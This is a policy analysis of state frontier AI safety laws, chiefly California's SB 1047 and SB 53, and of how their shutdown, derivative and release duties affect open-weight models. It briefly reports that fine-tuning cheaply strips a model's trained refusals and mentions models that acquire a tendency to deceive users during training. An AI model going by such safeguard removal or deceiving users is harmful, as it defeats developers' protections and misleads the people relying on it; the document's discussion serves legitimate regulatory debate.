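# Designing state frontier AI safety laws that leave room for open model release

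## Frontier models, open weights and the state laws in force

State frontier AI safety laws place duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. California enacted the first in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. All three target rare and severe events, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a destructive cyberattack without human supervision. Many developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access, while others publish their models for anyone to download. A duty that is easy for a company selling access can be impossible for one that has published its model, so the drafters in each state have had to decide how to deal with this difference.

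### Training, weights and fine-tuning

Current AI models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) defines model weights in statute as the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that help determine how inputs become outputs.

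Training sets those numbers. The developer's computers run huge quantities of text through the network, compare its prediction of each next word or fragment with the actual one, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After very many repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned. The finished product is a set of files containing the weights, with a comparatively small amount of code to run them.

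Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Coverage under the state laws depends on it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold today, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2026), which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

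Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant and to teach the model to refuse some requests. Anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune the model. A person who changes a model that someone else trained and released is a downstream modifier, and the copy or altered version is a derivative. Fine-tuning also counts toward the legal threshold of 10^26 operations. The law firm Cooley points out in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that later training could push a model over the threshold even if the original run stayed below it.

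### Hosted models and open release

Users reach a hosted model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, only through the developer's servers, which run the model and send back only the answers. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights, and users can run the model on their own machines. A model released this way is open-weight, whatever its license. Licenses vary, and some forbid particular uses, but a license is a legal promise and does not technically prevent anyone from running the model.

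The developer's position after release differs in four ways.

| Power | Hosted model | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The developer can log requests and look for misuse. | The developer cannot see what happens on other people's machines. |
| Patch | The developer replaces the model on its servers, and every user gets the new version. | The developer can publish a corrected version. Old copies stay as they were until their holders choose to replace them. |
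| Refuse a user | The developer can close an account or block a country. | The developer can turn people away from its own services only. It may sue over a breach of license, if it learns of one. |
| Withdraw | The developer switches the model off. | The developer can take down its own download page. Existing copies keep working, and their holders can pass them on. |

Open release weakens two kinds of safeguards. Developers fine-tune a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run other safeguards on their own servers, such as filters on requests and answers, identity checks, and usage limits. The server-side safeguards do not apply when someone downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere. The trained refusals are part of the weights, so they are included in the download, but a downstream modifier can remove them by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies.

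When a developer releases a model's weights, control over each copy passes to whoever runs it. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people use open-weight models through a commercial hosting company, which can log requests and close accounts just as the original developer could have done. People who run a copy privately have no such oversight.

On June 12, 2026, the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked non-U.S. citizens from using two models, Mythos and Fable, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Anthropic, which developed both, runs them as hosted models and could therefore cut off access. If the weights had already been public, the directive would not have affected copies on machines abroad.

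### Why people value open release and why others fear it

Supporters of openness see the June directive as a good argument for holding one's own copy of a model. Derek Slater (2026) writes in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that a developer generally cannot take widely used open software back from the people who have built on it. He also cites privacy, since a model on a local machine sends no sensitive data to a provider, and local control, since users can adapt the tool to their own needs. Open weights also help competition, because a small firm can build on them without paying for a training run or depending on a rival for access. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organizations signed a letter that made a similar case and asked policymakers for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. Researchers who have the weights can also examine a model's internal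 workings and repeat one another's experiments on a version that will not change, which a hosted service rarely allows.

Critics fear open release because of this same permanence. If someone discovers a month after release that a model can give serious help with a weapon, the developer of a hosted model can add a filter or switch the model off, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a warning and a better version. The people most interested in the dangerous capability have no reason to upgrade. Users can also remove the model's trained refusals, so critics will judge an open model by what it could do without its safeguards.

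Slater replies, drawing on the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that a model's safety depends in large part on where and how people deploy it, so rules can apply to the deployment. This argument is persuasive for a hospital or bank running an open-weight model, because a regulator can identify and inspect such organizations. It is much weaker for a malicious user with a private copy, the user the frontier laws are mainly meant to address. How much to worry about that user depends on how capable the model is and on what the user could already do without it.

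### The laws so far

California made the first attempt with SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have imposed duties on developers starting before training, including a requirement that they be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the model, according to the official digest of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and commissioned a study. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which resulted, set out principles under the motto "trust but verify" and took no position on any particular bill.

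Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law that September and relies mainly on disclosure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* groups its requirements under four headings. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue, must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they make a new frontier model available, must report critical safety incidents to the state, and may not retaliate against employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. SB 53 omits the first bill's shutdown duty, which critics had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

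New York moved toward California's position. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and in March 2026 she signed an amended version that, as Cooley shows, takes much of its wording from SB 53. The amendments removed a ban on deploying any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Illinois also followed California but became the first state to require annual audits by independent third parties.

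| Law | Decision | Takes effect | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Veto, September 2024 | Never | Safety duties from before training, including a shutdown capability |
| SB 53 (California) | Signature, September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signature, December 2025; amendment, March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Close to SB 53, with faster incident reports and no whistleblower section |
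| Public Act 26-15 (Connecticut) | Signature, May 27, 2026 | October 1, 2026 | For frontier developers, whistleblower protection only |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signature, July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027, with most duties from January 1, 2028 | SB 53's main duties plus annual independent audits |

Connecticut's frontier provisions are easy to miss because they take up one section of a long act on online safety. *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, dates the act's signing to May 27, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published in late October, named only California, New York and Illinois. The provisions require no public disclosure from developers, as the law firm Davis Polk confirms in *Connecticut’s AI legislation*. The act's definition of deployment covers making a model available to others for "use,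 modification, copying or combination with other software", which describes an open release as well as a hosted service.

As of December 2026, only the California and Connecticut laws are in effect. The New York and Illinois laws both start on January 1, 2027, but the Illinois act imposes few duties at first. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) lists annual disclosure statements and a prohibition on false statements for 2027, and frameworks, transparency reports, audits and incident reports for a year later. So far only California has experience of how developers behave under the disclosure duties, and it has less than a year of it. Congress could also displace the state laws, as the White House has urged.

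In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes as a framework for independent verification organizations and a registry for AI auditors. Both laws concern the people who check AI systems, and neither is specific to frontier models. In November the state published recommendations that go much further. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists mandatory baseline standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These proposals are not law. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, notes that California currently has no such shutdown power.

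### When a law deters open release

A state law deters open release, even without mentioning it, when it requires something that only a developer in control of the model can do, or when it imposes a burden that grows with what strangers do with the model.

SB 1047's shutdown duty is the best-known example of a demand for control, but the problem predates AI and extends beyond it. Slater describes a 2025 California law that requires operating system providers to collect each user's age at account setup and pass an age range to applications. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but many versions of Linux, the free operating system, come from volunteers who distribute code and keep no user accounts. To comply, they would have had to redesign the whole project around a central registry. Legislators responded with a revision that exempts anyone distributing an operating system under terms that let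 recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Slater argues that duties should depend on what an actor actually knows and controls, not that open projects should escape regulation.

Costs that grow with strangers' conduct are different because a developer may comply on the day of release and still face a bill later. Suppose a statute fined developers for every serious incident involving their model or any derivative of it. A company that hosted its model could limit incidents by watching for misuse and closing accounts, but one that had published its weights would owe fines for the acts of modifiers it had never heard of, and could not reduce the total or estimate it well beforehand. Cautious lawyers would advise against publishing even if they expected few incidents.

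Many duties fall outside the definition. A transparency report costs about the same to write whether ten people download the model or ten million, and developers of hosted models must write one too. The duty is still a burden, and a developer with little money might abandon a release because of it. Those who hold that no state should burden open release will also object to it. But a state can address a fixed cost by lowering it or exempting small developers, whereas neither step would fix a requirement to exercise control that the developer has given up.

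The deployment ban in the original RAISE Act is harder to classify. It applied to hosted and open-weight models in the same words, but a company hosting a model could argue that the remaining risk was reasonable because it could monitor use and withdraw the model. A company publishing weights could not make that argument. Where only those powers would reduce the risk to an acceptable level, the ban deterred open release. People who think some open releases should be prevented would call this the correct result, since the model really is riskier without those safeguards. Their opponents would call it a prohibition on openness in neutral wording. The word "deter" here describes only the law's effect, on which both sides could agree.

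California's November recommendations include a requirement that developers of large AI systems demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They leave whoever drafts the bill with the same question of whether the duty covers copies outside the developer's control. An open-weight developer can switch off its own servers and remove its own download page, so open release remains possible if the duty stops there. If it extends to every copy in existence, no developer could publish the weights of a covered model and comply. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, 2026.

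## Whether SB 1047 would have deterred open release, clause by clause

SB 1047 never took effect, but its critics and sponsors argued for much of 2024 about how it would affect open release, and Senator Wiener rewrote it several times in response. The enrolled bill, which both houses passed at the end of August and sent to the governor, is a good place to look for the two kinds of deterrent described above: duties that only a developer in control of the model can meet, and burdens that grow with what other people do with the model. By August the shutdown duty, which had drawn the best-known objection, no longer covered copies held by other people, but developers still had a duty to take reasonable care over other people's modified versions.

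### The amendments

The Senate passed the bill in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1, and most of the changes that matter to open developers came later, in the Assembly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the June changes in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its analysis for a June 18 hearing. Nathan Calvin described the August changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

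| Subject | Earlier wording | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or "similar or greater performance" | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing |
| Responsibility for a fine-tuned model | In May, the original developer's without limit | The fine-tuner's, from 3 × 10^25 operations if the cost exceeds $10 million |
| Shutdown | In June, any "covered model", plus derivatives under the developer's control | Only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" |
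| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" | Reasonable care |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, under a Board of Frontier Models |

The performance test would have covered more models every year as developers learned to do more with less computing, eventually including small open projects. The $100 million threshold that replaced it would have had the opposite effect. In Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee pointed out that as computing became cheaper, companies could train increasingly powerful models without ever spending that much. He wrote this the week Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model, by far the most powerful open-weight model up to then. Meta had trained it with less than half the computing needed to reach the bill's threshold, so the debate was about future releases.

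The fine-tuning threshold helped people who modified open models at the expense of the developers who released them. An interim version set it at 25 percent of the computing used for the original model, which the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill, welcomed in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. Calvin presented the later $10 million threshold as a protection for open source, because anyone who spent less on fine-tuning would have no obligations. But the original developer remained responsible for models modified below the threshold, as Mowshowitz explains in *Guide to SB 1047*.

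The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" mattered to every developer. Critics had claimed that companies would have to prove their models safe, but Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that the bill said reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. Brookings expected the new standard to produce less rigor but make the law more predictable, because courts have hundreds of years of precedent on reasonable care.

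The amended bill dropped the new Frontier Model Division but gave its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency, which would update the compute thresholds, issue safety guidance and regulate auditors. The bill kept the Board of Frontier Models to approve that work and expanded it from five members to nine, one of them from the open-source community.

### Duties limited to what the developer controls

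Section 22602(k) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a full shutdown as halting the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered model or derivative "controlled by a developer". Section 22603(a) required the developer to be able to carry out a full shutdown before training began. A developer that released its models openly could comply, because it needed only to be able to halt its own training runs and switch off its own servers. The sponsors' walkthrough, *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, confirms that the duty did not cover copies that other people were using after a release.

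That wording took several drafts. The early June version covered machines within the developer's "custody, control, or possession", with an exception for some kinds of license that the California Chamber of Commerce found needlessly hard to interpret. The committee simplified the definition and assured the open-source community that it could "rest easy", but the new text applied the control limit only to derivatives, not to "a covered model". Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, then opposed the bill, arguing that the duty would kill open-source AI because nobody can control a model after releasing it. Brookings accuses other opponents of misrepresenting the bill but is less sure that Li did, since the unqualified phrase could have included a model already released. The final amendments applied the control limit to covered models as well.

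*All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) also reports Li's fear that people who build on open models would avoid any model that a shutdown could make inoperative. Nothing in the enrolled bill would have let a developer disable a downloaded copy, but Section 22604 left a narrower route to a shutdown. It would have required operators of very large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models, once that customer was using enough computing to train a covered model. A company that ran open weights on rented hardware at that scale could therefore have lost access to that hardware, though few downstream users would ever have been so large.

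The bill left the word "controlled" undefined. If a developer publishes its weights and also supplies them to a cloud company under a contract the developer can cancel, a court might find that the developer controls the cloud company's copies. To avoid that dispute, a drafter could define control as the practical ability to stop a copy from running.

An open developer could also have met the cybersecurity requirement. Section 22603(a)(1) required reasonable protections against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers. An open developer can protect its weights before release as well as any other developer can. Once it releases them, the public's access is authorized, and the copies people hold are derivatives that the developer doesn't control. The clause did have the same drafting flaw as the shutdown definition, because "controlled by the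 developer" followed "derivatives" and did not clearly apply to "the covered model". A hostile reader could have argued that the developer had to prevent unsafe changes to a model it had published. That argument is weak, since the bill counted even unmodified copies as derivatives, but legislators could have ruled it out in a few words.

The same limit applied to incident reports. A developer would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about a safety incident affecting its model or a derivative it controlled, so it would not have had to track what other people did with their own copies.

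SB 53's drafters considered a lighter approach to shutdown. In its 2025 analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described amendments under which developers would disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but would not have to maintain that ability.

### Duties that followed the weights

The shutdown requirement was amended to cover only copies the developer controlled, but the rules on testing, safeguards, attribution and release still applied to derivatives outside the developer's control. This brought back much of the difficulty that the amendment had removed.

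Testing would have been the easiest of the four requirements for an open developer to meet. The bill would have required the developer's safety protocol to describe how it would assess the risks of post-training modifications, which covered fine-tuning, adding tools, combining the model with other software and removing safeguards. The developer has the weights before anyone else, so it can fine-tune away the model's refusals and measure what the resulting model can do.

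A developer could not test every possible modification, though. In June the committee doubted that a developer could guarantee its model's safety against fine-tuning that used nearly a third as much computing as the original training. The committee compared a leaked and possibly unreliable figure for GPT-4's training data, 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), with OpenAI's statement that behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning samples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. On those figures, a modifier can start to alter a model with about one 65-millionth of the data used to train it. The August amendments eased the problem by requiring reasonable care in the evaluation, which a developer could meet by testing the modifications a competent adversary would be likely to attempt.

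The safeguards clause was harder to satisfy. Section 22603(b)(3) required developers to take reasonable care to put "appropriate safeguards" in place to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm, meaning mass casualties or a comparable disaster. A developer that hosted its model could cite its filters and account checks. An open developer would have had mainly the safeguards it could build into the weights, and Brookings cites evidence that committed people could strip those from the open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. This mattered only if the model was dangerous without its refusals. In that case, the developer would have had to make the weights themselves safer, perhaps by leaving hazardous material out of the training data, or not release them.

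The bill's guidance on reasonable care would have done little to reassure an open developer in that situation. Under Section 22606(b), courts were to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, the rigor of its risk assessment, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of "comparably powerful models". Those developers could well have been companies with hosted models, whose protocols include monitoring that an open developer cannot carry out. The factors were not conclusive, so an open developer could have argued that the comparison was unfair, but it could not have known in advance whether a court would agree. It also could not use its license to shift liability under the act to users, because Section 22606(c) voided contract terms that did so in exchange for access.

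The attribution clause gave developers no good reason to withhold a model, though it left some uncertainty about how much effort would be enough. It required them to take reasonable care to ensure, "to the extent reasonably possible", that the actions of a model and its derivatives, and any critical harms that followed, could be traced to those models. Tech Policy Press' *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* argues that this demands surveillance incompatible with open release, and likens it to making a paper company monitor what its customers write. But an open developer that cannot see how people use its model has no reasonable way to trace every output, and Mowshowitz reads the clause as not requiring it to. The developer might have had to use whatever marking technique was practical at the time.

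Section 22603(c) was the provision most likely to stop a release. It prohibited making a covered model or derivative available if there was "an unreasonable risk" that either would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The enrolled bill was narrower than the committee's June text, because it required a risk that models "will" cause such harm, where the earlier text had referred to models that "can". Even so, an open developer would have had to consider how others might modify its model. The developer could have complied if the risk was acceptable even with the model's safeguards removed. If the risk was acceptable only with monitoring, the clause would have blocked an open release, as would the deployment ban in New York's original RAISE Act.

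### The critics and the replies

Lee based his argument on the duties covering derivative models. He thought Meta might be unable to vouch for every fine-tuned version of a model, and might be able to comply only by keeping the weights private. When he wrote, before August, the standard was still reasonable assurance. The change to reasonable care weakens his argument but does not defeat it, because he also expected corporate lawyers to take the safe course wherever a plausible reading of a law exposed the company to large losses. Under reasonable care, a developer would still have asked its lawyers whether a jury, after a disaster, would think the release had been reasonable.

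Lee compared the model to a truck, which someone can fill with fertilizer and diesel fuel and turn into a bomb. A law that made manufacturers certify against this would in effect ban trucks. Language models might help defenders find weaknesses in computer systems more than they help attackers, and Lee could not tell whether a court would let Meta weigh that benefit against the risk. Mowshowitz answered that reasonable care always balances costs and benefits. That is true of ordinary negligence law, but the four factors in Section 22606(b) all concerned how the developer managed risk, and none mentioned the benefits of release. A legislature that wants courts to count those benefits should add them to the list.

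Mowshowitz accepted that the bill might block some releases. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," he told Lee. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, called the bill a "bare minimum" and warned that open models carry risks of irreversible harm, according to Kohler. People who share that view of future models will regard the derivative duties as the bill's main achievement, while those who expect ordinary misuse, at a level society already tolerates from other technologies, will see them as a heavy burden that adds little safety. Better drafting could not have settled that disagreement, but it could have made the drawbacks of each choice clearer.

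Wiener told an audience at Y Combinator, the startup investor, "My goal is not to shut down open source." Kohler records that he pointed to the $10 million fine-tuning threshold and the amendments limiting key duties to models under the developer's control. Those changes answered the complaints about shutdown and small fine-tuners, but they did not change the original developer's responsibility for derivatives.

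The sponsors had a better answer on that point in the definition of critical harm, which excluded harms that the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model had not caused or materially enabled (section 22602(g)). The sponsors' walkthrough predicts that judges would often apply a but-for test, asking whether the malicious actor could have caused the harm anyway. In Calvin's example, the original developer would not be responsible if a bad actor modified a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch. This limit would have protected developers whose model contributed little to the harm, but not those whose release gave an attacker something he could not otherwise have had, which is the case that critics of open release worry about.

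A second exclusion covered harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Earlier drafts had excluded any harm that would not have been significantly harder to cause without the model. The committee thought this too generous, since the maker of a robot that stabbed people could argue that anyone can pick up a knife. The replacement excluded harms from publicly accessible information, and the August amendments added that an ordinary person must be able to get it. Calvin explains that harm from a model that pieced together a bioweapon from obscure virology papers would still count, even if every paper was public.

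The exclusion covered only information available "from sources other than a covered model or covered model derivative". If one company had already released a covered model that gave a certain answer, the next company could not have treated that answer as public. It would have had to argue under the causation test that its own release made no difference. In June, the committee had raised the opposite concern, that information from an advanced model might spread online and then pass as public. The final wording partly addressed that concern, but it disadvantaged later open releases.

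Andrew Ng, a machine learning pioneer, argued in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that the state should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. He also told the Y Combinator audience that he would struggle to work out what compliance required. The bill deliberately left out such detail because its sponsors wanted developers to choose their own methods, and Bengio praised it for imposing no particular tests or designs. A developer with an established legal department can work with a flexible standard, but one deciding whether to publish weights that it can never recall would learn only afterward whether the decision was lawful.

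Brookings adds that tort law already requires reasonable care, so the bill would have made open release harder only where it required more than tort law does. It concedes that a jury might find unrestricted release of a dangerous model unreasonable. The bill would still have added to existing law, because tort suits usually follow an injury, whereas Section 22603(c) would have applied on the day of release and the Attorney General could have asked a court to enforce it by injunction. Calvin describes the bar for an injunction as high, since California law requires a threat of irreparable injury. Irrevocable release of a dangerous model is one of the easier cases in which to allege such a threat.

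### A fault in the definition of a derivative

All of these duties depended on what counted as a "covered model derivative", and the enrolled definition contains what looks like a drafting error. The June version of the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The enrolled text kept that ceiling and added a condition that the cost "exceeds ten million dollars". The same condition made sense earlier in the bill, where it helped determine when a fine-tuned model became a new covered model with a new responsible developer. In the definition of a derivative, however, it excluded every copy fine-tuned for $10 million or less.

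| Fine-tuning run | Enrolled text, read literally | Sponsors' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 × 10^25 operations, under $10 million | Not a derivative | Derivative |
| Under 3 × 10^25 operations, over $10 million | Derivative | Derivative |
| Over 3 × 10^25 operations, under $10 million | Neither a derivative nor a new covered model | Derivative |
| Over both | New covered model | New covered model |

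Read literally, the bill would have given the original developer duties only over modifications by well-funded companies, and not over the $2.50 modification that removes a model's refusals. Nobody in the debate seems to have wanted that. The sponsors' walkthrough defines a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model, and Mowshowitz treats every fine-tune below the threshold as the original developer's responsibility.

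Law firms summarized the definition of a derivative differently. Pillsbury listed fine-tuned models as derivatives with no minimum cost, much as the sponsors did. Kilpatrick's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047* (2024) mentioned unmodified copies and changes unrelated to fine-tuning but left out fine-tuned copies. Covington, on its blog Inside Global Tech, kept the $10 million figure but wrote that a derivative needed "at least" 3 × 10^25 operations, where the bill had "not exceeding". Under Covington's wording, models that the bill treated as new covered models would have been derivatives.

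A court would probably have adopted the sponsors' reading. Section 7 of the bill provided for liberal construction to carry out the bill's purposes, and the testing rules covered post-training modifications of any cost. The Attorney General could also have argued that a cheaply modified copy was still a copy "combined with other software", a separate category of derivative, or that the original model had itself materially enabled the harm. An open developer therefore could not safely have relied on the gap in the definition. Drafters could easily close it by defining a derivative as any copy or modified version that does not itself qualify as a new covered model.

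### The veto

Governor Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not mention open release. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models proved equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large model performed them. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He accepted the need for safety protocols and enforceable consequences, and he allowed that California might have to act alone.

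Newsom may have had other reasons for the veto. ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* reports that he had warned earlier that month of a "chilling effect on the industry". Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, does not believe that Newsom really thought the bill wasn't comprehensive enough, and suggests that he made a political calculation under heavy lobbying. Whatever the motive, the veto is poor evidence that the open-source critics were right about the enrolled text.

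Acting on Newsom's stated objections would also be awkward for anyone who wants to protect open release. Extending the duties to smaller models would cover the universities, startups and volunteers that the $100 million floor exempted, many of whom publish their weights. Rules based on deployment would have to apply to whoever runs each copy, because the developer of an open-weight model often does not know where copies are running.

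## Choosing an approach among the proposed alternatives

Newsom's veto left open what California should pass instead of SB 1047. Researchers, investors, companies and officials have proposed at least seven alternatives, some before the veto and some after it. Depending on the proposal, the main burden would fall on the developer, the business that runs a model, the person who misuses it, or the government that wants to restrict the model, and an open developer would fare very differently in each case.

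### Disclosure before other duties

The working group that Newsom commissioned after the veto wanted to start by making more information available. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended that developers publish how they obtain training data, test their models, reduce risks and protect unreleased weights. To help verify what developers say, it also recommended legal protection for outside evaluators who test models in the public interest, protection from retaliation for employees who report dangers, and a government system for collecting reports of harm after release. The group had evidence that companies disclosed little voluntarily. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they disclosed, gave them an average of 31 percent for information about reducing risks and 15 percent for information about their models' effects after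 release.

Anthropic proposed a narrower version in July 2025. Its transparency framework would apply only to the largest developers, with suggested cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Those companies would have to publish a safety framework and a summary of the testing of each new model, and lying about whether they followed their safety framework would be illegal. SB 53 takes much the same approach.

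An open developer could do nearly all of this, because it can test a model and write the documents before it publishes the weights. The working group found that open developers already disclose more than others on average, especially about how they build their models. But they cannot easily report how people use a model after downloading it. The group suggested getting that information from whoever distributes or runs the model. For example, a download site could publish the number of downloads, and a hosting company could publish the number of queries. Neither figure would cover what people do with private copies, but the developer would not have to supply information it does not have.

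Critics object that a company can disclose a great deal without changing anything, a danger the working group calls "transparency washing". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The working group replies that public disclosure gives journalists, researchers and officials the information to hold companies to account, and legislators evidence for deciding whether to go further. This answer is reasonable for hosted models, since a company can add safeguards after public criticism, but it is weaker for an open release, which the developer cannot take back.

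### Punishing harmful uses

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants legislators to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development. Prosecutors and agencies would enforce existing laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection against people who use AI to break them, and legislators would write new laws only where they found gaps. Neither open developers nor companies that host their models would have new duties before release. Andrew Ng made a similar argument for regulating applications when he opposed SB 1047. a16z invests in AI startups, so it also has a commercial reason to prefer this approach.

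Some use-based laws would be much more burdensome. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, criticize one such bill in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The bill, Texas's HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments whenever an AI system could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or certain other services. Its definition of a decision was so broad that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a vacancy on social media. Developers could still have legally released open models, but many businesses would have had a reason not to use them. That criticism does not apply to a16z's version, which relies on enforcement after someone has broken the law.

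Its weakness is that prosecution follows the harm, and a person planning mass murder already faces the most severe penalties available. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers, such as a tendency to deceive people, arise during a model's training, and that its users would have little ability to detect or correct them. Supporters can reply that an attacker needs more than a model, so governments can make the other steps of an attack harder, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or strengthening critical infrastructure. Those precautions make sense under any approach, though they would do little about a model that deceives its users.

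### Regulating deployment but not release

Jeremy Howard, chief executive of the AI research company Answer.AI, wanted the law to act earlier than a prosecution but still leave open developers alone. He had already written to the drafters of SB 1047 to oppose the bill (Howard, 2024, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*). Two months later, he proposed as an alternative that legislators regulate only the deployment of models, not their release (Howard, 2024, *What policy makers need to know about AI*). He defined release as making a model's weights and code available to others, and deployment as running a system that uses them, whether inside a company or for the public.

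Howard reasoned that weights are a list of numbers, which can do no harm until someone runs them in a system whose outputs affect something. A deployed system's safety depends on how its operator builds it, and a regulator can examine its input and output filters, human oversight and appeals process. He would have kept much of SB 1047's structure but replaced "covered model" with "covered system", counting the training compute of every model in the system, including fine-tuned and merged ones. A company that only published weights would have had no duties, while one running a large public service on them would have had to show that the service was safe.

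Howard gave an example of why a developer cannot guarantee how a model will behave after releasing it. Qwen 2, a Chinese open-weight model, followed the Communist Party's line when users asked about Taiwan or the detention of Uyghurs. Another group fine-tuned it for about 0.03 percent of the original training time, and the new version described the mass internment of Uyghurs and abuse in the camps. Most American readers will consider this change an improvement, but the same technique also removes a model's refusals.

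After publishing the essay, Howard added a note that California's privacy committee had told him the bill's definitions were originally meant to cover systems. The enrolled bill still applied to releases.

Howard's proposal would not stop a malicious user who deploys a private copy and ignores the law. Howard concedes that another developer could always remove the safeguards from an open system, but says that regulation of this kind can only define which behavior is legal. He compares AI models to encryption and the printing press, which people have also used to cause harm, and argues that restricting releases in California would drive developers out of the state and leave Americans dependent on Chinese models.

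Chinese open-weight models had surged in popularity by July 2026, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), although no state had prohibited American companies from publishing theirs. State safety laws therefore cannot be the main reason for the surge. The popularity of Chinese models also counts against a state ban, since blocking an American release might not keep similar weights off the internet.

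### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the large companies at the frontier, whichever models they produce. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They consider training compute a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Which companies lead and how much they spend change more slowly than their models do, and a legislator without technical training can follow both.

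The two authors do not settle what a covered company should have to do, and mention options from disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear plants. In one of their examples, a company would report at regular intervals on dangerous new capabilities in any model it was training, storing or deploying, so nobody would have to decide whether a fine-tuned version counted as a new model. The company would also disclose any major decision made between reports that was likely to add substantially to the risk of severe harm.

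This approach would exempt most small open developers and downstream modifiers. A large open developer could also comply, as long as its duties concerned its own conduct, though it might have to disclose a decision to publish powerful weights. But part of the argument for the approach doesn't fit open release well. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They contrast banks with drug makers, who generally cannot make a medicine riskier after shipping it. An open-weight model is more like the medicine, because the developer can do little to change the copies people already have. Supervising the company is therefore most useful before the release.

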